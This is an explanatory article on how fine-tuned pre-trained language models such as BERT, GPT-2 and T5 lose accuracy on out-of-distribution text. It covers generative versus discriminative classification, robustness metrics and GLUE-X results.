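# How pre-trained language models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text, and whether generative or discriminative models hold up better in text classification

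## Pre-trained language models, text classification and the meanings of "generative"

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed set. A common example is classifying the sentiment of film reviews as *positive* or *negative*. Most readers would label "The plot drags but the cast is wonderful." as *positive*. Spam filters and news sorters also classify texts, but with other labels. Some tasks involve two texts. In natural language inference, the label records whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

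Since about 2018, the usual way to build a text classifier has been to take a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text, and train it further on labelled examples. The classifier tends to make more mistakes on text from a new source than on text like its training examples. Researchers have asked whether "generative" models lose less accuracy on new sources than "discriminative" ones. The answer depends on what the two words mean, and researchers use them in at least three ways.

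Most of these models date from 2018 to 2020 but are still in heavy use. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of the base version of BERT in March 2025 alone.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Google's model of that name, describes the two steps. In pre-training, the network trains on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. Both the training task and its answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning then starts from the pre-trained weights and adjusts all of them on labelled examples of one task. SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, has about 67,000 such examples.

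The network turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). To get a label out of it, Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token in front of every text and take the final vector at that position, C. They multiply C by a new weight matrix W, which has one row per label, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one:

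p(y|x) = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Here x is the text and y is the label. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct label on each training example. The new layer is called a classification head. In the base version of BERT, C has 768 entries, so a two-label head has 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million from pre-training. Nearly all of the classifier's weights therefore start at their pre-trained values, so one might expect the choice of pre-training task to affect accuracy on unfamiliar text.

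All the models below are Transformers. Each layer of a Transformer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted average over other tokens in the text, an operation called self-attention. An encoder model, such as BERT, can average over the whole text, while a decoder model, such as GPT-2, can use only what comes before each token. Some models have both an encoder and a decoder.

### What each model learns to predict

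The review sentence above has nine tokens, if each word is one token and the full stop counts.

BERT learns to fill in blanks. During training, 15 percent of the tokens are chosen at random, and most of them are replaced with a mask symbol. In a short sentence, that is about one token. The network might receive "The plot ____ but the cast is wonderful." and have to assign a high probability to "drags". It can use "but" and "wonderful" as clues because it sees both sides of the gap. The mask symbol never appears in fine-tuning, so to reduce the mismatch Devlin and colleagues use it for only 80 percent of the chosen tokens. They replace another 10 percent with random tokens and leave the rest unchanged. BERT is also trained on next-sentence prediction, in which it is given two passages and must decide whether the second followed the first in the source.

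RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture and its fill-in-the-blank task, but draws a new pattern of blanks each time the network processes a text, so "drags" may be missing on one pass and "cast" on the next. *RoBERTa* (2019) compares this method with the original procedure. RoBERTa also drops next-sentence prediction and trains on 160 GB of text, over ten times as much as BERT, according to the summary in *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024).

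*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks together. The smaller one, the generator, fills in the masked word as BERT does, giving perhaps "The plot thickens but the cast is wonderful." The main network, the discriminator, then judges whether each of the nine tokens is original or replaced. Here "thickens" is replaced and the other eight are original. (If the generator happens to guess "drags", that token counts as original.) This makes training more efficient, because the discriminator gets a training signal from every token, while BERT gets one only from the masked tokens. After pre-training, Clark and colleagues discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator.

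GPT-2 predicts the next token. From "The" it has to predict "plot", from "The plot" it has to predict "drags", and so on to the full stop. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives this as the entire objective, applied to 40 GB of web text. The attention pattern enforces it: as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation explains, each token can attend only to earlier ones. The prediction of "drags" thus gets no help from "wonderful". In exchange, the separate predictions multiply into a probability for the whole text, or add up if one takes logarithms:

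log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

BERT does not provide such a sum. If two tokens are missing, it predicts each one separately, as if they were independent of each other given the visible words.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) is an attempt to combine the product rule with two-sided context. The network still predicts tokens one after another, but in a random order. Nine tokens can be ordered in 362,880 ways. If "drags" comes last, the network predicts it from all eight other tokens. If "drags" comes just before "wonderful", the network predicts "drags" without using "wonderful", then uses "drags" to help predict "wonderful". Only the order of prediction changes, and the network always receives each token's original position in the sentence. To make training easier, the network predicts only the last few tokens in each order.

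T5 has an encoder that takes in text and a decoder that writes an answer. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, remove 15 percent of the tokens and replace each run of neighbouring removed tokens with a single numbered placeholder. In an illustration with three tokens removed, the encoder might receive "The plot (1) the cast (2) wonderful." The decoder should then write "(1) drags but (2) is (3)", where (3) marks the end. Writing only the missing pieces keeps the output short and reduces the computation needed for training.

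BART has the same two parts, but its decoder has to write out the entire original. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of damaging the input. For their large model, they replaced each selected stretch of text with a single mask symbol and shuffled the order of the sentences. Given "The plot ____ cast is wonderful.", the decoder should produce all nine tokens of the original. One mask symbol may stand for several missing words or none, so the model also has to predict how many are missing.

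### In-distribution and out-of-distribution text

Text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, which here means the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. For a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, held-out SST-2 sentences are ID. Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source but the task and labels stay the same. OOD text may well resemble something in the pre-training text, and outsiders often cannot check this for the largest recent models, because their makers do not publish that text.

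A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and its test data. Three kinds come up repeatedly.

A change of domain alters what the texts are about or how people write them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the benchmark *GLUE-X* to test models in this situation. They fine-tune on SST-2 and test on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart. A classifier trained on sentences from film reviews might then have to label "The battery drains fast but the screen is gorgeous." The label is still *positive*, but much of the vocabulary is new. The IMDb reviews are also about films, so a new source doesn't always bring a new subject.

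When label frequencies change, the proportion of each label shifts, but the texts within each label stay the same. Suppose half the training reviews are positive, and the classifier is then used on a complaints page where nine in ten are negative. The shift makes little difference for most reviews, but it matters for ambiguous ones such as "Well, that was certainly two hours long." If happy and unhappy viewers are equally likely to write that sentence, the chance that it is positive was 50 percent in the training source and is 10 percent on the complaints page. A classifier that has learned the training proportions will overestimate that chance.

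A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. If nearly every training review that mentions Spielberg is favourable, a classifier can score well on that data by treating his name as praise, but it will then misclassify "Not even Spielberg could rescue this script." GLUE-X gives the example of "This movie was so unbelievably bad", where deleting "movie" should not change a sound classifier's prediction because the word carries no opinion.

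Real shifts combine these kinds of change. Moving from film reviews to phone reviews changes the vocabulary, probably changes the share of complaints, and may also invalidate shortcuts the model learned.

### Three things called "generative"

The GLUE-X benchmark lists BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet as discriminative models, BART, T5 and GPT-2 as generative ones, and ELECTRA as both. Two years earlier, Clark and colleagues had written that BERT's pre-training task trains the network "as a generator", and that ELECTRA's discriminator departs from the generative approach. Both usages are valid because "generative" can describe the pre-training objective, the architecture, or the rule by which the finished classifier picks a label, and a model can be generative in one respect but not the others.

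When "generative" describes the pre-training objective, it covers any task in which the network has to produce text. This includes every model above except ELECTRA's discriminator, which only evaluates existing text. Some researchers use a stricter definition. The XLNet paper stresses that BERT does no explicit density estimation, meaning that, unlike GPT-2 and XLNet, it never learns a probability for a whole text. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) places BERT's objective in between, calling it pseudo-generative because filling in blanks approximates learning the whole distribution.

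When "generative" describes a model's architecture, it usually means that the model can readily write text, which in practice means that it has a decoder. GPT-2, T5 and BART have decoders, but BERT does not. Lewis and colleagues note that BERT cannot easily be used to generate text because it predicts missing tokens independently of one another. Models that differ in architecture tend to differ in training objective too, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains a difference between models. Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, but even these differ in both attention pattern and objective.

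"Discriminative" and "generative" also describe how a classifier chooses a label, which is a separate distinction. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the text given each label, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. GPT-2 can do either. It becomes a discriminative classifier when a classification head is added, as with BERT. The GPT-2 classifier in vLLM, a software library for running language models, has an extra scoring layer and classifies from the last token, the only one whose representation can draw on the whole text. To classify a movie review generatively, one puts the label before the review and compares how probable the review is after "positive" and after "negative". Kasa and colleagues also describe a pseudo-generative version, in which the label comes after the review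 and the network, trained on the text and label together, predicts the label.

So GPT-2 with a classification head is a generatively pre-trained discriminative classifier. That may sound like a contradiction, but it is how the GPT line began. In the paper on the first GPT, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, describe their method as generative pre-training "followed by discriminative fine-tuning". Their recipe has a wrinkle, though. While fine-tuning the head they kept some next-token prediction going, so that the quantity to maximise was

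log p(y|x) + λ log p(x), with λ = 0.5

With λ = 1, the two terms would add up to log p(x, y), the log of the joint probability of text and label, which is what a pseudo-generative classifier learns. With λ = 0, only the discriminative term is left. Values in between give a training objective partway between pseudo-generative and discriminative, although the first GPT always predicted the label from p(y|x).

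Conversely, people call BERT discriminative because it is usually used with a classification head, but it was pre-trained to restore missing text. It can also use this ability to classify text without a head. Kasa and colleagues append "The label is ____" to the text and have a BERT-style network fill in the blank, which makes it pseudo-generative.

T5 is a discriminative classifier by the labelling rule, though it is easy to mistake for a generative one because it writes its answer out as a word. Given a positive review, it should produce "positive", and Raffel and colleagues would count an output such as "hamburger" as wrong. Fine-tuning trains T5 to predict only the label, not the review, so it learns p(y|x).

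All seven models are discriminative classifiers when fine-tuned as their developers describe or, for GPT-2, with the usual classification head. Comparing the "generative" and "discriminative" models in the GLUE-X list therefore means comparing kinds of pre-training and architecture. It does not show whether classifying by the probability of the text given the label, p(x|y), would work better than classifying by the probability of the label given the text, p(y|x).

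| Model | Pre-training objective | Architecture | Labelling rule after standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | Restore masked tokens: generative in the broad sense | Encoder | Discriminative, with a head |
| ELECTRA | Spot replaced tokens: discriminative | Encoder | Discriminative, with a head |
| XLNet | Predict tokens in shuffled order: generative | Single network with context from both sides | Discriminative, with a head |
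| GPT-2 | Predict the next token: generative | Decoder | Discriminative, with a head |
| BART | Restore the whole damaged text: generative | Encoder and decoder | Discriminative, with a head on the decoder |
| T5 | Write the missing spans: generative | Encoder and decoder | Discriminative, with the label written as a word |

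## How the loss of accuracy is measured

To measure the loss, researchers fine-tune a model on one source and score it on held-out in-distribution text. They then score the same model, with its weights unchanged, on out-of-distribution text.

Researchers fine-tune a model with several learning rates and batch sizes and save checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way, so they must choose which version to test. Yang and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the best ID score. Choosing by OOD score would produce better OOD results, but it would require labels from the new source, which a person deploying the classifier usually lacks. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, also select on ID data, arguing that nobody can realistically know the shift in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call a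 method for improving OOD accuracy incomplete unless it comes with a selection rule.

### Gaps, ranks and groups

Write A_ID for a model's score on ID text and A_OOD for its score on OOD text. The two most common measures of loss are

gap in points = A_ID − A_OOD

relative decay = 100 × (A_ID − A_OOD) / A_ID

These can put models in different orders. Here are three invented classifiers for a task with two equally common labels:

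| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 78% | 14 | 15.2% |
| B | 84% | 74% | 10 | 11.9% |
| C | 60% | 52% | 8 | 13.3% |

Model A has the highest OOD accuracy, B the lowest relative decay and C the smallest gap. A is the best choice for anyone who only needs correct labels on the new text. Guessing would score 50 percent, and neither the gap nor relative decay takes this into account. C's gap is small, but C started only 10 points above guessing and lost 8 of them, or 80 percent of its advantage, while B lost 29 percent of its advantage.

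The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. In the GLUE-X results, T5-small ranks twelfth of 19 fine-tuned models by average OOD score but fifth by relative decay.

Averaging over tasks raises another problem, because tasks use different metrics and some spread the models much further apart than others. A single task can then dominate the average. The Friedman rank avoids this by ranking the models on each of n tasks and averaging the ranks:

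rank_F = (1/n) Σᵢ rankᵢ

A model that comes first, fourth and first on three tasks has a Friedman rank of 2. The drawback is that a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 10 points. A Friedman rank computed from OOD scores also measures OOD performance, not the loss of accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is designed to expose shortcuts. Researchers divide the test texts into groups by label and by whether the shortcut feature is present, and report the lowest accuracy in any group g:

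worst-group accuracy = min_g A_g

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 held-out film reviews mention Spielberg, and 950 of those are favourable. A classifier that treats his name as praise labels all 1,000 as positive and gets 950 right. If it is also right on 95 percent of the other 9,000 reviews, its overall accuracy is 95 percent. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it misclassifies all 50 unfavourable reviews that mention him. This test doesn't require text from a second source, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut and mark the texts that contain it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists two text datasets suited to such tests. In CivilComments, the toxicity of a comment correlates with the demographic groups it mentions, and in MultiNLI, negation words correlate with the label *contradiction*.

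### The ID–OOD trend line

A model may score higher on unfamiliar text simply because it is a better classifier everywhere. To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted the OOD accuracy of 78 standard image classifiers against their ID accuracy. The points lay close to a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

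ρ = A_OOD − β(A_ID)

β(A_ID) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy A_ID. An ordinary model has ρ close to zero, even when the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy is large.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and several image datasets. For 1,060 models tested on the image set CIFAR-10 and a later recreation of it, CIFAR-10.2, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation in OOD accuracy. Training for longer or on more ID data moved models along the line.

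The line is straight only if both axes are stretched, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Miller and colleagues stretch them with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns 50 percent into 0, 90 percent into 1.28 and 98 percent into 2.05.

They also give a simple model in which such a line arises. Each example is a vector of d numbers, scattered around a mean of +μ for one label and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The two labels are equally common. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

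A_ID = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and adds a displacement of length b in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the displacement barely affects the classifier. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(A_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(A_ID)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set α to 0.7 and γ to 1. On the resulting line, a model with 90 percent ID accuracy should have about 81.5 percent OOD accuracy, and a model with 98 percent ID accuracy should have about 92.5 percent. The second model has a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy (5.5 points instead of 8.5) and a smaller relative decay. Because both models lie on the line, they both have an effective robustness of zero. A third model with 90 percent ID accuracy and 84 percent OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness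 of 2.5 points.

The calculation assumes that the direction of the displacement is unrelated to the classifier. This assumption fails when a shift reverses a shortcut the classifier relies on. It can also fail in the model's favor. Miller and colleagues note that pre-training data may contain information about the new source and so lift a model above the line, which happened in their experiments on some datasets but not others.

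### Does the trend hold?

Even Miller and colleagues found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95 percent ID accuracy scored between about 50 and 95 percent on images from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same dataset more closely. They took ten pre-trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds. In nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. They attribute the inverse relationship to shortcuts, because a model that relies on them more is more accurate on ID data and less accurate on OOD data.

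Researchers usually keep only the checkpoint with the best ID score. This discards the checkpoints that would reveal any trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, so researchers may wrongly conclude that none exists. The rule is still defensible for comparing models as people would deploy them, but the results apply only to the selected checkpoints, which may not have the best OOD accuracy a model could reach.

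The evidence from text is mixed. Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between ID and OOD performance on WildTime-arXiv, a text dataset with shifts over time, and in another team's results on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts. That team's question-answering experiments, with milder shifts, showed the usual positive relation. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that ID performance alone determined OOD performance in many cases. Yang and colleagues report a roughly linear relation on most GLUE-X tasks and an inverse one on MRPC, a paraphrase task, but the MRPC scores they list for 19 models correlate positively, at about 0.6.

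Work published in 2025 puts more weight on how researchers build the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show a positive trend because their OOD data do not include harmful changes in shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched within OOD test sets and found coherent subsets, concealed when all the examples were pooled, on which the trend does not hold. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) turn to the training data in *Accuracy on the wrong line* and show that wrong labels, together with irrelevant features, can make the trend negative. In one of their image experiments, it stayed positive if training stopped before the model had memorised the wrong labels.

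In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model that does unusually well on one OOD test set also tends to do so on another. They fine-tuned two families of decoder models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples of natural language inference data and tested checkpoints throughout training on seven other datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, then calculated how far each checkpoint lay above or below it. This distance amounts to effective robustness, applied to checkpoints of one model.

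Results on different datasets were not consistently related. For some pairs of datasets, checkpoints above the curve for one tended to be above the curve for the other, while for other pairs they tended to be below it. The correlation for the same pair could even change from positive to negative between models. One 30-billion-parameter OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0 percent on MNLI but 49.7 percent on PAWS, where guessing gives 50 percent.

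ID accuracy is therefore a reasonable first predictor of OOD accuracy for language models, at least under mild shifts. Effective robustness on a single test set is much weaker evidence, because it may not carry over to other test sets.

### Difficulty, labelling rules and familiar text

A gap can appear even if a classifier transfers perfectly, because the new test may simply be harder. One remedy is to train a second copy of the model on the target source, meaning the source of the OOD test, and see how well it does there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the difference between this copy's score and the transferred model's score the target drop. It is related to the ordinary gap as follows:

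gap in points = target drop + (ID score on the training source − ID score on the target source)

The term in brackets measures how much harder the target source is. In their illustration, a model scores 90 on source A when trained there, 80 on B when trained on B, and 70 on C when trained on C. Transferring between these sources can then produce four kinds of result:

| Trained on → tested on | ID score on training source | ID score on target source | OOD score | Gap in points | Target drop |
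|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| A → C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| C → A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| C → B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 |

The first two rows have the same gap, but in the second row the transferred model outperforms one trained on the target source. In the third row, accuracy rises by 15 points, which hides the loss caused by training on the wrong source.

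Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts. For fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for an average of 83 percent of the variation in the gap for natural language inference and 34 percent for sentiment analysis. If each source is used for training as often as for testing, these differences cancel out and the average gap equals the average target drop. Many benchmarks lack this balance because they always train on one source and test on others.

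The method needs labelled training data from the target source. Without it, a human baseline can help. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few ID examples, then had them label 1,000 texts from each OOD dataset. Human scores fell from 87.1 on the ID tests to 80.1 on the OOD tests, a loss of 7.0 points. ELECTRA-large, the best model on the OOD tests, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a loss of 14.6. If harder texts lower models' scores as much as people's, difficulty explains about half of ELECTRA-large's loss. That is a big assumption, because texts that are hard for people may not be hard for models.

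Miller and colleagues tried a third approach for images, testing models trained on neither source. These models also did worse on the recreated CIFAR-10 test than on the original, but the drop was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual loss came from the recreated test being harder, and part came from training on the original source.

Different labelling rules can also lower the OOD score. GLUE-X tests grammatical acceptability with questions from English exams, where a wrong answer makes the text unacceptable. One such text is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't". It is wrong mainly because the answer contradicts itself, which a classifier trained to judge single sentences might reasonably miss. The two remedies handle such cases differently. A model trained on the target source learns the new rule, so the target drop still includes the accuracy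 lost by not knowing it. People who have seen only ID examples don't know the rule either, so comparing the model with them removes at least some of that loss.

A gap can also be misleadingly small if the OOD test texts were in the pre-training data, because the model may do well on texts it has already seen. If only the ID test texts were there, the gap would be too large. Boglioni and colleagues used two detection methods to look for signs of test texts in the pre-training data of OPT and OLMo2, but most of the results were inconclusive. OLMo2's pre-training data are public, but the researchers found it hard to search such a large collection directly.

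### Distance between datasets

Researchers often want to know how much two sources differ before testing a model, or whether a larger difference leads to a larger loss of accuracy. The simplest estimate of this difference is word overlap, such as the share of distinct words in the test set that also appear in the training set. Word overlap doesn't capture similarities in meaning, so "superb" and "excellent" count as unrelated.

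Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares sentence vectors instead. Yang and colleagues sample the same number of sentences from each dataset and run them through a pre-trained model such as RoBERTa. Call the resulting vectors u₁ to uₘ for one dataset and v₁ to vₙ for the other. A kernel function k gives each pair of vectors a similarity score, and

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(uᵢ, vⱼ)

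where the first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. The first two terms are the average similarities within each dataset, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If sentences within the datasets have average similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, and sentences from different datasets have an average similarity of 0.5, then MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.5. For two samples from the same source it should be close to zero.

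In theory, distance limits the loss. As Miller and colleagues explain, classical results have the form

|A_ID − A_OOD| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d is a suitable distance between them. A distance of 0.3 would allow any change from a 30-point loss to a 30-point gain, so the bound gives little idea of the actual result. The distances in such theorems can also take labels into account. Word overlap and MMD, as used here, compare only the texts, so they would be unchanged if the second source reversed every label.

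Calderon and colleagues tested how well distance predicts loss, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sources differ in their word frequencies. For fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, the divergence had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with the gap in points and 0.73 with the target drop. For natural language inference, the correlations were only 0.02 and 0.16.

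## How much accuracy fine-tuned models lose

Published losses for fine-tuned models range from zero to more than 50 points. Much of this spread comes from the choice of test. On the GLUE-X benchmark, BERT-base loses about 4 points on one task and 42 on another, while the average losses of all 19 fine-tuned models differ by no more than four points.

### Comparisons with older models

In 2020 it was unclear whether pre-training helped on unfamiliar text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on seven datasets. The pre-trained models were all encoders, namely BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The older models included a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, and several networks built on word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Some of these networks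 were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory, and others were convolutional networks, which look at short stretches of words.

To create a distribution shift, the researchers either split one dataset by its metadata (by type of restaurant, for example) or paired two datasets that share a task. One such pair was SST-2, which has short extracts from critics' film reviews, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by the public. They trained on each and tested on the other:

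| Model | SST-2 → IMDb | Gap in points | IMDb → SST-2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 → 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 7.6 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 → 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 26.3 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 87.4 → 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 11.4 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 85.3 → 81.0 | 4.4 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 8.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 → 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 4.3 |
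| BERT-large | 93.6 → 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 → 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 → 91.0 | 3.4 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores.)

When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the convolutional network lost no more accuracy than BERT-base. Pre-training had a much clearer advantage when models were trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, and higher ID accuracy doesn't explain it. The GloVe LSTM and BERT-base were half a point apart on IMDb, but BERT-base was 7.7 points better on SST-2, so it had more of the effective robustness described in the previous section.

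RoBERTa loses 2.8 points when it moves from SST-2 to IMDb, partly because IMDb is slightly harder for it. Even when trained on IMDb, RoBERTa scored 94.3 there, only 1.5 points more than the version trained on SST-2. The difference in difficulty accounts for the other 1.3 points.

Other shifts had little effect. BERT-base, trained on Yelp reviews of American restaurants, scored 90.8 percent on other reviews of American restaurants and between 91.0 and 92.0 percent on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. Over all pairings of the four cuisines, no pre-trained model lost more than 2.8 points. But the word2vec convolutional network lost at most 2.6 points, so a change of cuisine is probably too mild a shift to separate good models from bad ones.

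For natural language inference, the researchers trained models on the telephone conversations in MNLI and tested them on two of its other genres, letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT-base's accuracy was 81.4 percent on telephone conversations, 82.3 percent on letters and 80.8 percent on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa's was 89.6, 90.0 and 89.4 percent, respectively.

The same models sometimes lost a great deal on other datasets. When predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, BERT-base transferred well between men's and women's clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music. In another task, models rated how similar two sentences are, and were scored by the correlation between their ratings and human ones, multiplied by 100. RoBERTa kept its score of 94 when moved from image captions to video captions, but fell from 91.3 to 75.5 when moved from news headlines to longer pairs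 of news sentences. On that second shift, the word2vec LSTM fell from 66.2 to −1.9, so its ratings had almost no correlation with the human ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pre-trained Transformers were "moderately robust". Their results support pre-training in general, but they tested no decoder models and neither T5 nor BART, so the results can't show which kind of pre-training is best.

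### The GLUE-X averages

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tasks. Their benchmark, GLUE-X, takes its training data from eight tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests, and adds 15 OOD test sets. They fine-tuned 19 models with 12 million to 774 million parameters, and also prompted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning them.

All 19 models had lower average scores on the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, with a mean relative decay of 20.05 percent. ELECTRA-large had the smallest decay, 16.33 percent. The smallest GPT-2 had the largest, 22.88 percent, as its average score fell from 79.30 to 61.16. No model was best on all eight tasks, and ELECTRA-large came first on only four.

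The human annotators' 7-point loss, reported in the previous section, is a relative decay of about 8 percent. The best model on each task beat them on three of the eight tasks: sentiment, sentence similarity and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On average, the annotators scored 5.5 points higher than ELECTRA-large, and nearly half of that lead came from the grammatical acceptability task.

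The human scores are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues call those on three tasks provisional, and using a second set of scores from the same paper would raise the human OOD average from 80.1 to 81.3.

### BERT-base task by task

An average over eight tasks hides most of the variation. These are the scores of BERT-base, with the gaps and decay calculated from them:

| GLUE task | What the model decides | ID score | OOD score | Gap in points | Relative decay |
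|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a review is positive | 92.89 | 89.36 | 3.53 | 3.8% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 66.79 | 59.54 | 7.25 | 10.9% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 91.05 | 78.31 | 12.74 | 14.0% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | 83.63 | 70.92 | 12.71 | 15.2% |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 83.71 | 67.68 | 16.03 | 19.1% |
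| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 89.40 | 67.49 | 21.91 | 24.5% |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 89.41 | 61.83 | 27.58 | 30.8% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 59.75 | 17.66 | 42.09 | 70.4% |
| Average | | 82.08 | 64.10 | 17.98 | 21.9% |

The sentiment result agrees well with the earlier study. BERT-base lost 4.4 points from SST-2 to IMDb in that study and 3.5 points over four sets of reviews in this one. RoBERTa-large lost 2.8 points in both.

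The small decay on RTE is misleading because BERT-base's score had less room to fall there than on MRPC. If guessing scores 50, the model started less than 17 points above guessing and lost 7 of those points, or over 40 percent of its advantage.

Models fine-tuned on one of the two paraphrase tasks are tested on the other and on a set of paraphrases from Twitter. Their large losses may come partly from differences in how the datasets are labelled. Two questions count as duplicates if the same answer would do for both, while two news sentences count as paraphrases if they report much the same thing. A borderline pair could get a different label under each rule.

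CoLA stands out most, making up 29 percent of the total gap over the eight tasks. Without it, BERT-base's ID average would be 85.27, its OOD average 70.73 and its relative decay about 17 percent instead of 21.9. Excluding CoLA for all 19 models lowers the mean decay from 20 percent to about 15, with a range from 12.5 percent for ELECTRA-large to 18.4 percent for the smallest GPT-2.

There are two reasons to treat the CoLA figure separately. One is the scoring scale. Most GLUE tasks use accuracy, sometimes combined with other measures, but CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 100 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. For two equally common labels and equally frequent errors on both, it is related to accuracy a (as a fraction) by

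Matthews correlation = 100 × (2a − 1)

Under those conditions, a fall from 59.75 to 17.66 would correspond to a fall in accuracy from about 80 to 59 percent, a relative decay of 26 percent, which is close to the figure for duplicate questions. CoLA's labels are not balanced, so the conversion is a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the 70 percent comes from the scale.

The other reason is the test itself. CoLA consists mostly of single sentences from linguistics publications, which linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable. For the OOD test, Yang and colleagues converted 304,277 multiple-choice fill-in-the-blank questions from school English exams. They filled each blank with either the correct option (acceptable) or a wrong one (unacceptable).

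Some wrong answers in an English exam are grammatical, as the post office example in the previous section showed. Another item describes a man as chief executive and then adds, after "In other words", that he runs the company. If the exam offered "on the contrary" as a wrong option, the text would be grammatical but illogical, and the conversion would label it unacceptable. The original item is labelled acceptable, even though it has a comma where a full stop belongs.

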